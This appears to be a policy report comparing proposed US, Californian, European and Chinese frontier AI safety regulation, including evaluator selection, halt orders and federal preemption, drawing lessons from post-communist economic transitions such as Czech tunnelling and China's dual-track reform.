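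California has already obtained stronger terms from OpenAI in another way. When the company restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over its nonprofit parent to secure 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain explains that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding on safety and security, and that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested model delays twice and met no resistance.

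This is more than SB 53 can do, and it apparently worked without a fine. But it depends on OpenAI's unusual history as a charity, so California could not impose the same terms on Google or xAI. The coalition also doubts the committee's independence and capacity. The committee's members serve part-time, it has no publicly known dedicated staff, and all members except Kolter also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

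In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine their developers until a year later. It had promised to work with signatories that did not meet the whole Code immediately. Models put on the market before the duties began must comply by August 2027. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover would risk up to €600 million, which could plausibly exceed the cost of a serious safeguard, but the Commission might not impose such a fine on a leading American company.

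### China as investor and customer

China steers its AI companies partly through state investment and purchasing. The state put about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) into a national AI investment fund in 2025. In 2021, a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in a ByteDance subsidiary, along with a seat on its board. Public bodies are also large customers. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that Chinese facial recognition companies produced more commercial software after they won police contracts that gave them access to a lot of data. In 2025, Beijing reportedly told state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips. As an investor or customer, a government can make such demands without passing a law, and can change them quickly. Any government that buys AI could similarly put safety requirements in its contracts. But most of China's spending has promoted growth,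 surveillance and independence from foreign suppliers. Outsiders can also rarely see what officials have asked of a company the state partly owns, whereas they can read what a developer owes the public in SB 53.

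## Who sets the acceptable risk, picks the evaluator and can stop a model?

American states let AI developers decide how much risk is acceptable, and the states' frontier AI laws give no official the power to stop a release. Several proposals in Congress would change this, but they differ on who judges the risk, who chooses and pays the evaluator, who can order a correction or a halt, and whether states may go further than federal law.

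### The proposals and who wrote them

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that also covered research funding and school curricula. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that they split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

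The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties as well as those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor each year to check compliance; register with the Commerce Department |
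| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

A company has to meet both financial tests. A company that spent $12 billion over three years but earned $4 billion would be in the middle tier, so no licensed evaluator would have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That restriction is odd because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computing power.

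Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and every day would count as a separate violation. After 31 days, the fines could exceed the $30 million cost of the safety standard in the earlier example. State attorneys general who opted in could also sue.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a rewritten version that would let stronger state laws stand. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

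Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their own bill, the SAFE AI Act, on the same day. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy is a Republican, and the other two are Democrats. All these legislators have a stake in a federal law because it would give Congress more say over a subject on which the states have led.

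Two further proposals come from companies that the law would regulate. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic has privately given members of Congress. The policy behind the bill would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. Anthropic has a particular reason to want limits on government power, because the Commerce Department suspended its model Fable 5 in June. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and investors like predictable rules.

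OpenAI's blueprint calls for compulsory testing by CAISI, the federal testing centre, within a deadline. It would also use certified assessors and override state AI laws. OpenAI would benefit because it would deal with one government instead of several, and the deadline would stop testers from delaying its releases.

### How much risk is acceptable

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. With B for the expected benefits, p for the probability of a catastrophe and L for the loss it would cause, the condition is

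B > p × L

Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $50 billion and has a 1% chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. It would still pass if the chance were 4%.

Weighing benefits against risks is reasonable in principle, as drug regulators do, since a law that tolerated no risk would forbid every capable model. But a patient who takes a drug gets both its benefits and its side effects, whereas the victims of an epidemic may never have used the model that helped to cause it. A developer can also use sales forecasts to support a generous estimate of the benefits, while nobody has good data on the probability of a catastrophe.

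A less obvious problem is that the test applies to the model as a whole. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would reduce the risk in the example from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard is clearly worth buying because it would save $5 billion on average, but the model passes without it. In negligence cases, American courts often ask instead whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost. If Congress added that question to the bill, the bill would be much stricter about very useful models, which may also be the most dangerous.

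The Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for frameworks and approve each evaluator's methods, and the evaluator would judge the developer. The developer would still choose its own thresholds, but someone outside the company would have to decide whether they were good enough.

Others want officials to set the standard directly. Governor Newsom's advisers, including Gillian Hadfield, recommended in November that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The September letter to the Senate from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asks Congress to set such standards too. In an outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed mandatory safety thresholds for companies to meet before they advance their models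 further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A fixed threshold would be easier to enforce than a requirement to weigh benefits against risks. But for biological weapons the threshold would have to be a test score. Somebody would still have to guess how that score relates to real danger, and the dispute is largely about who should make that guess.

### Who picks and pays the evaluator

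The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license evaluators but let each developer hire its own. Evaluators applying for a license would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, although AI companies would be their obvious customers.

The bill contains some protections against the evaluator becoming too close to the developer. The evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time. It would lose its licence if models it had verified proved to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a fix that the developer didn't make.

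That exception could lead evaluators to protect their licences by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, much as doctors order unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Officials might then overlook an important warning.

Evaluators themselves would have little to fear from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue an evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection makes sense, because few nonprofits would take the work if a single disaster could bankrupt them. But the main thing keeping evaluators careful would then be the threat of losing their licence. As with regulatory markets, that threat is weak if there are few evaluators.

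The government could assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them. The best evidence for doing so comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally hired the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was about 59%. In an experiment with the regulator, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some plants. A central fund paid the assigned auditors, and other inspectors checked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

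The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain the whole result. Inspectors can also measure smoke twice, while a judgement about an AI safeguard is harder to recheck. If the government assigned evaluators, an administration could send a friendly one to a company it liked and a hostile one to a critic. Random selection from a licensed pool would prevent that, if the pool contained enough people who understood the models. A simpler improvement would be to collect fees from all very large developers and pay evaluators from a common fund, even if developers kept some choice of evaluator.

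Anthropic's draft would make evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and Amodei's later outline would place them inside companies with "employee-like access". Better access helps evaluators find problems, but it doesn't remove the financial reason to play them down. OpenAI's blueprint relies on CAISI's testers, who aren't paid by developers. But CAISI is small and exposed to political pressure, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint's certified assessors don't exist yet.

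Employees could notice things that these evaluators would miss. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report safety incidents confidentially, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations of the law itself.

The official who would license the evaluators also has an insecure position. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the bill establishes the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary, and the bill sets no fixed term.

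### Orders to correct or stop

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A suspension could cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

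"Imminent catastrophic risk" covers more than the phrase suggests. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk largely follows California's, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Such a risk is imminent when it is "present or impending", which, read literally, allows the disaster itself to be some way off. A Secretary could argue that a missing safeguard against biological weapons meets this definition, though a court might disagree.

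Anthropic's draft is much more restrictive. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The harm would have to be on roughly the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused that much harm. But the test concerns future harm, so a judge could halt a model before it had hurt anyone.

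There are good reasons to require a judge, even though Anthropic has an interest in the requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. A developer could not seek ordinary court review until the order became final, so a mistaken or politically motivated order could block a product for weeks. Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the current Secretary's family influenced his decisions on chip exports.

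The argument against it is that judges need evidence, and officials may have only an alarming test result and a few days. The 72-hour order that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed elsewhere looks better than either design, because officials could act at once but would have to go before a judge almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act would also bar other federal officials, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have protected Fable 5, which the government suspended on different grounds, and a future administration could suspend another model that way.

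A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems a company offers to others. The breach began in a test with an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

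None of this helps much with ordinary failures. An evaluator under the FRONTIER Act could recommend a correction, but no clause plainly requires the developer to make it. The Under Secretary might fill this gap by regulation, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Congress could also explicitly empower the Under Secretary to order corrections, adding a missing step to the enforcement pyramid. An order could identify the weakness and set a deadline but let the developer choose the remedy. Developers would reasonably want a quick appeal, since evaluators will sometimes be wrong.

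### A safeguard that fails a week before release

Suppose one of these proposals is in force. A very large developer plans to release a model on 8 March, but on 1 March its evaluator finds that a filter meant to block help with biological weapons fails too often.

Under the FRONTIER Act, much depends on whether the evaluator considers the risk imminent. If it does not, and the finding overturns its earlier approval, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. Even if it sends the report at once, the deadlines are too late:

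- By 8 March, the developer tells the evaluator what it has done or plans to do about the filter.
- By 15 March, the evaluator gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
- By 22 March, the developer sends its response and the evaluator's opinion to the Under Secretary.

If the evaluator uses its full seven days, each date falls a week later. This procedure does not forbid the developer from releasing the model in the meantime. The Under Secretary can order another assessment but cannot delay the release.

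The developer's own framework offers the best remaining chance of stopping a model. If it promises adequate safeguards before release, releasing the model might break that promise. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could then ask a court for an injunction. A developer with a vaguer framework would be harder to stop.

If the evaluator considers the risk imminent, it has to notify the Commerce Secretary by 4 March. The Secretary could issue a provisional order the next day, which would take effect as soon as the developer received it. The developer would have until 15 March to ask for a hearing. If it asked on that last day, the Secretary would have until 14 April to decide. The provisional order would lapse on 19 April, so the Secretary would then have five days to replace it with a final order.

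Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The Commerce Department would then have from 4 to 8 March to persuade a judge. Courts can issue temporary orders that quickly, but the department would need to have its evidence ready. If the risk fell short of the draft's threshold, the government could not block the release.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have announced an emergency power for "serious and immediate danger" but no deadlines, and are still asking experts for advice on the text. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the outcome would depend on whether CAISI had finished its own tests and what Congress allowed it to do about a bad result.

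| Proposal | If the evaluator sees no imminent risk | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The release can go ahead, unless it breaks the framework and a court stops it | Commerce hears by 4 March and can halt the model itself |
| Anthropic's draft | The government cannot block the release | Commerce hears by 4 March and can ask a judge to halt the model |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Penalties are possible if the release breaks the law's safety requirements | Officials can use an emergency power, with no announced deadlines |
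| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI's test matters more than the evaluator's finding | As in the previous column, unless Congress adds an emergency power |

Evaluators will often be able to show that a filter is weaker than the developer thought, but will probably be able to show only rarely that a disaster is near. A simple rule could cover the more common case by barring the developer from releasing a model for up to 30 days while an evaluator's adverse finding remains unresolved. In the earlier example, a month's delay was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points. A reduction that large is easier to believe when the delay responds to a specific, known weakness than when every model is delayed for routine review.

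This rule would give evaluators real power, so developers would have more reason to hire lenient ones. It would work much better if developers did not choose their own evaluators.

### Whether states can go further

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, has caused more opposition than any other part of these bills. The June draft would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. The legal researcher Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its preemption would make it harmful overall. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen called the draft "disastrous" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026).

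Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption clause in July. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting. States could still protect children, apply general laws and regulate how people use AI. These changes won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the draft's preemption. But the bill also dropped the three-year limit, so the narrower clause would be permanent.

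The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws.

The bill would also leave a gap between state and federal oversight. It sets no later date for preemption, so states would presumably lose their powers as soon as the president signed it. Developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The largest developers would not need an evaluator until a year after the Under Secretary licensed one able to take on a client. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027 and the first such evaluator got its licence on 1 October that year, some of the most important federal checks might not start until October 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of the same problem in OpenAI's blueprint, under which preemption could take effect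 long before the methods and assessors meant to replace state law are in place.

A court could make the gap permanent by striking down the federal disclosure rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill does not tie preemption to the federal duties. Even after such a ruling, states might be unable to enforce their own rules. Congress could fix both problems by starting preemption in each area only when the federal duty begins, and ending it if that duty ends.

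The industry's main argument for a single federal rule is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions.

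We can learn little about frontier safety from that figure, even if it is accurate, because the association counted AI laws of every kind. Only three states have passed frontier laws of this type, and those laws largely overlap. A better argument for a federal ceiling is that if developers build every model to meet California's rules, Californians in effect choose the rules for people in Texas, who cannot vote in California.

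States can also correct mistakes that Congress does not fix. California tried a regulatory approach without audits, Illinois added them, and the FRONTIER Act then adopted the idea. A federal ceiling on state rules would have prevented Illinois from adding audits.

Trahan's original bill would have blocked stricter state laws, but her November revision would override only weaker ones. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also promise "a floor – not a ceiling". Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

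A federal floor is hard to apply when a state law is stricter in some ways and weaker in others. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is clearly weaker than a federal deadline of 72 hours. But a state law that required reports within 48 hours and left out thefts of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone would be stricter about time and weaker about scope. Congress could avoid years of lawsuits by comparing laws one duty at a time and naming an official to settle doubtful cases.

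### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill generally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, so they will need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and, if everyone votes, 290 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 senators might support an AI safety bill but doubts Congress could override a veto without weakening the rules. President Trump opposes binding regulation, and in March his administration asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, as Lennett reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026).

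Trump has also tried to restrain the states without going through Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

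An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but this kind of pressure may still work. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission then proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's original act as preempted where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to do this.

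California has meanwhile kept adding rules. Newsom has signed the bills on private verifiers and AI auditors, and his advisers want the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. By 1 December, Trahan had not released the full text of her revision, although Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote that month. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

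## What economic transitions teach, and where the comparison fails

When central planning ended, Eastern European governments had to write company, securities and contract laws for firms that now made their own decisions. Governments setting baseline rules for AI face a similar problem, because they have to decide which terms to set for companies they do not run.

The economists and lawyers who studied these reforms compared countries. Their studies do not discuss AI, so the parallels with AI developers are inferences.

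The direction of change also differs. Planners withdrew from firms they had owned and supervised for decades, while governments are now becoming involved with AI developers they have never run. The transitions are therefore better evidence about which rules independent firms need than about how officials can learn an industry from scratch.

### Strict rules in Warsaw, loose rules in Prague

*Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) compares Poland with the Czech Republic. Both countries left communism in 1989 and reformed quickly, and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development rated their reforms almost equally. Their courts were similarly weak, and one index gave both 5 out of 10. Their company laws were also close, with Poland scoring 3 and the Czech Republic 2 on a six-point scale of protection for small shareholders.

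The large difference was in securities law.

| Term | Poland, law of 1991 | Czech Republic, law of 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Independent commission | Office in the finance ministry |
| Before public trading | Permission and a prospectus | Neither |
| Financial reports | Monthly, quarterly, half-yearly and annual | Annual |
| Large shareholdings | Owners declare stakes from 10% upwards | No duty to declare |
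| Taking control | Owners of more than half must offer to buy the rest | No duty to offer |
| Brokers | Exam and a duty of "honest trading" | Largely formal licence |
| Place of trading | On an exchange | Anywhere |

Václav Klaus, who led the Czech reforms as finance minister and then as prime minister, said he only had to "apply the economic philosophy of the University of Chicago". The investment funds that later abused the government's rules did not exist when it settled them, so their lobbying does not explain the rules. A government can write weak rules simply because it expects the market to correct mistakes.

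The Czech state had given citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies, and many people handed theirs to investment funds. Some fund managers then enriched themselves through a scheme that became known as tunnelling:

1. A fund with a large stake in a company agrees with the company's managers to set up a new firm, which they control together.
2. The fund sells its shares to the new firm below the market price, so the fund's own investors lose.
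3. The company sells assets or products to the new firm too cheaply, so the company's other shareholders lose as well.

Czech law made all this easy because it allowed shares to be sold outside an exchange, let the buyer stay anonymous, and did not require anyone to buy out the remaining shareholders.

| Result | Poland | Czech Republic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies in 1995 | 65 | 1,698 |
| Listed companies in 1998 | 218 | 283 |
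| Private companies' first share sales for cash, 1991–98 | 136 | 0 |
| Money raised through public share issues, 1996–98 | About $2.5 billion | 0 |
| Market value in 1998, as a share of GDP | 14.1% | 24.2% |

The Czech market remained larger relative to the economy, and the figures for money raised leave out some sales of new shares to existing shareholders. The fall in the number of listed companies is also weak evidence against Czech regulation, because voucher privatisation had put well over a thousand companies on the exchange at once and many would probably have left under any rules. That mass listing does not so easily explain why no private Czech company made an initial public offering in eight years.

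Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one comparison and that the results could have other explanations. Hungary's experience partly supports theirs. Its rules were stricter than the Czech ones and looser than the Polish ones, and its results mostly fell in between. Five new private companies had listed there by 1998, though foreigners controlled three of them. Hungarian companies raised about $80 million in 1997 and 1998, while Polish companies raised more than $2 billion.

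The Czech case is also a test of self-regulation. The funds formed associations, but some of the most powerful members were tunnelling, so the associations did little to stop it. A company could in theory have used its charter to promise investors better treatment. Investors would have had to rely on slow and inexperienced courts to enforce the promise, and no such charters appeared.

The Polish commission, by contrast, used its powers. In 1994, it revoked the brokerage licence of Bank Śląski, which owned the country's largest broker, because the bank had favoured insiders when allocating shares. The finance ministry opposed the decision. A broker could appeal to an administrative court, but the penalty took effect before the appeal was heard, so court delays hurt the broker rather than the regulator.

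Polish firms remained free to decide what to make, what to charge and whom to hire. But the government's terms were demanding, and some were direct commands, such as the duty to trade on an exchange. For AI, the Polish example therefore supports something much closer to Europe's rules, or to a licensing system for evaluators, than to California's SB 53. The Czech government also required annual reports and prohibited false statements in a prospectus, but those rules did not protect investors.

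### Why an official would bother to investigate

A strict law is useless if officials do not apply it. Glaeser and colleagues model an official facing a group of suspects, some of them guilty. The official can let everyone go, punish everyone, or investigate and punish only the guilty.

Let b be the value the official places on getting a case right, a the reward for each punishment, c the cost of an investigation, and p the share of suspects who are guilty. The official's average payoffs per case are:

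- letting everyone go: (1 − p)b
- punishing everyone: a + pb
- investigating: b + pa − c

Suppose that b is 10 and one suspect in five is guilty. An official who lets everyone go is right four times out of five, which is worth 8 on average. An official who investigates is always right, which is worth 10 before subtracting the cost of investigating. If that cost is 3 and there is no reward for punishing, investigating is worth only 7, so the official lets everyone go.

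The reward and the cost together determine what the official does:

| Cost of investigating (c) | Lets everyone go | Investigates | Punishes everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | Reward below 8.75 | Reward above 8.75 |
| 3 | Reward below 5 | Reward from 5 to 6.25 | Reward above 6.25 |
| 5 | Reward below 6 | Never | Reward above 6 |

When investigating costs officials little, almost any reward leads them to enforce the rules carefully. At a cost of 3, the government has to set the reward within a narrow range. At a cost of 5 no reward works, because a larger one would only lead officials who ignore violations to punish the innocent instead.

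Poland's commission had more reason to find violations because its only job was to police the market, and frequent reports made violations easier to find. In other places, overzealous officials were a real danger. According to *New Comparative Economics*, the transitions produced successful regulation as well as officials who used their powers selectively against new businesses.

In AI, safety reports, access to models and protection for whistleblowers all make it easier to investigate. Congress should therefore worry about any bill that gives officials a stronger motive to stop models without making the models easier to examine. The government's own testers apparently had little influence on the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. The theoretical model predicts this kind of decision when officials have strong political motives and poor information.

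But the economic model assumes that an investigation always reveals the truth. An investigator can establish whether a broker cheated a client, but nobody can yet establish how much an AI model raises the risk of an epidemic. In the economic model's terms, the cost of investigating that risk may be too high for any reward to work. The choice would then be between letting every developer go ahead and restricting all of them, including careful ones. Glaeser and his co-authors suggest that a society might then prefer leniency. Leniency is reasonable for suspected insider trading, but much less clearly so if one mistake could kill thousands of people.

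### A company law for weak courts

Russia's reformers knew their courts were weak and tried to write a law that would not depend on them. *A Self-Enforcing Model of Corporate Law* (1996) describes a model statute that Kraakman and Black helped develop and that became the basis of Russia's law on joint-stock companies. They argued that statutes from rich countries would not suit Russia because those statutes assume that courts, markets and business customs will restrain whoever controls a company.

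Their alternative was to let outside shareholders protect themselves through votes. One method is cumulative voting, in which shareholders can give all their votes for the board to a single candidate. If S shares vote for n seats, a shareholder can be sure of one seat with any number of shares above

S / (n + 1)

With one million shares and nine seats, 100,001 shares are enough. Under ordinary voting, someone with 500,001 shares could fill all nine seats.

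Another protection covers deals in which a manager or large owner has a personal interest, such as the sale of a company's oil to a firm the manager owns. Directors and shareholders who have no stake in the deal must approve it. A judge then only has to check whether they voted for it, not decide whether the price was fair.

A statute could apply this design to AI by requiring a developer to get consent for a release from people who gain nothing from it, whether they sit on a board committee or work for an independent evaluator. A court could easily tell whether they had consented, even if it knew nothing about the model. OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee, which can halt a release, already works a little like this.

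However, such a law works only if people inside the company want to use their votes. Minority shareholders do, because their own money is at risk. The people an AI model might injure are not shareholders, so the law would have to appoint someone to act for them and give that person a reason to be strict.

Russian companies often lacked large outside shareholders. A survey cited in *Does Russia Need a Securities Law?* (1997) found that outside investors with stakes large enough to influence management held a majority in only 11% of privatised companies. In the rest, the new voting rights probably gave much less protection.

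Four years after they described the model law, two of its designers and a colleague explained why the wider reform had failed. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance*, Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) say they too had expected profit-seeking private owners to revive the economy. They conclude that rapid mass privatisation is likely to lead to large-scale theft by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has institutions that can prevent it. Russia made matters worse by selling control of its largest companies cheaply to people who then used their wealth to corrupt officials and block reform. Taxes, crime and bureaucracy also left honest businesses with little reason to invest.

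Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons*, likewise trace the trouble to how Russia first divided up ownership. On this view, a better company law could have had only a limited effect, because the people it was meant to restrain already controlled the companies. They also had more to gain from breaking the rules than most Polish managers did, since few Polish companies were as valuable as a Russian oil producer.

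In Russia's "loans for shares" scheme of 1995–96, a few well-connected businessmen acquired stakes in major companies, and many people blame the scheme for slowing the country's growth. Treisman (2010), in *"Loans for Shares" Revisited*, agrees that officials appeared to run it corruptly but rejects most other parts of the conventional account. Theft by insiders is therefore better established than its effect on the wider economy.

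The Russian experience still shows how little a statute can achieve by itself, since Russia's could not create honest judges. Berglof (2003) writes that policymakers came to see enforcement as a bigger problem than the content of the law, at least in transition and developing countries. Frontier AI differs in that American and European courts work, but AI regulators lack knowledge, which a statute cannot create either.

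Hay, Shleifer and Vishny (1996) argue in *Toward a theory of legal reform* that the law in a transition should accommodate existing business practice, so that people take their disputes to court and not to the mafia. California did something similar when it gave legal force to the safety frameworks that developers were already writing. Companies are likely to comply with such a law because they have to change little. But the law then starts from whatever the companies had found convenient, and convenient practices can include harming outsiders, as they did at the Czech investment funds.

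### Keeping the plan while freeing the rest

China instead kept its production quotas in the 1980s but let firms sell whatever they made beyond the quota at market prices. Lau, Qian and Roland show in *Reform without Losers* why such a reform can avoid hurting anyone. The quotas protect people who depended on cheap planned goods, while the free market for additional output makes the economy efficient.

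In an invented example, a steelworks must deliver 100 tonnes of steel to a state factory at 50 yuan a tonne. The factory values this steel at 100 yuan a tonne. The steelworks could make another 50 tonnes at a cost of 60 yuan a tonne, and new private firms would value that extra steel at 90 yuan a tonne. The market price is 80 yuan a tonne.

If the government frees all prices at once, the state factory has to pay 80 yuan a tonne instead of 50 for its 100 tonnes and loses 3,000 yuan. With two tracks, it still pays 50 yuan a tonne.

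| Change in yuan | Steelworks | State factory | New firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free all prices at once | +4,000 | −3,000 | +500 | +1,500 |
| Keep the quota and free the rest | +1,000 | 0 | +500 | +1,500 |

The economy gains the same 50 extra tonnes either way. The steelworks gains less from the two-track reform, but the state factory no longer has a reason to oppose it.

The steelworks still has an incentive to cheat. If it diverts 20 quota tonnes to the market, it earns an extra 600 yuan and the state factory loses 600 yuan buying replacements. The reform therefore works only if the state keeps enforcing the old plan. Lau, Qian and Roland state this condition explicitly in *Pareto-Improving Economic Reforms through Dual-Track Liberalization*. The plan must also have been feasible, since nobody can enforce a quota that a factory is unable to meet.

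China's experience did not fully match the model. In the example, anyone who could get steel at the planned price could resell it for a profit of 30 yuan a tonne. Bramall's *Chinese Transition Paths* argues that people with access to cheap state goods became a rich class by reselling them, and that much of China's present inequality began this way. He accepts that the system may have increased output, but objects to calling it a reform without losers.

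AI laws also create two tracks when they treat old and new models differently. The European Union gave developers until August 2027 to make models already on the market comply with its rules, while newer models had to comply earlier. The extra time reduces opposition, as the Chinese quotas did. It also gives developers a reason to present a new model as an update to an old one, just as the Chinese system gave producers a reason to pass planned steel off as surplus. Officials can limit this only if they can tell how much a model has changed.

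The Chinese government relaxed one set of duties while it enforced another, which is the part of the reform that matters most for baseline rules. Lawmakers could similarly make developers keep their present safeguards in full and let them experiment only with additional ones. The comparison is imperfect because the quotas protected identifiable buyers who complained when steel did not arrive, whereas nobody outside a developer would notice if a safeguard quietly disappeared. An evaluator would therefore have to check that the safeguards were still in place.

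### Reform that stops halfway

In *Winners Take All* (1998), the political scientist Joel Hellman argued that the more serious resistance to reform in post-communist countries came from people who had gained from its early stages. Reformers had expected resistance mainly from people who lost by reform, such as workers whose factories closed. But managers had taken over their firms and were stripping the assets, bankers were profiting from distorted financial markets, and local officials were protecting monopolies in their regions. All of them would have lost money if the government had completed the reforms.

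Hellman found that coalition governments with frequent changes of leadership often reformed further than secure governments. He took this as a sign that political competition keeps early winners from capturing the state. His evidence is a correlation across a modest number of countries, and wealthier countries closer to Western Europe also tended to have more competitive politics. But his interpretation fits what Kraakman and his co-authors saw in Russia.

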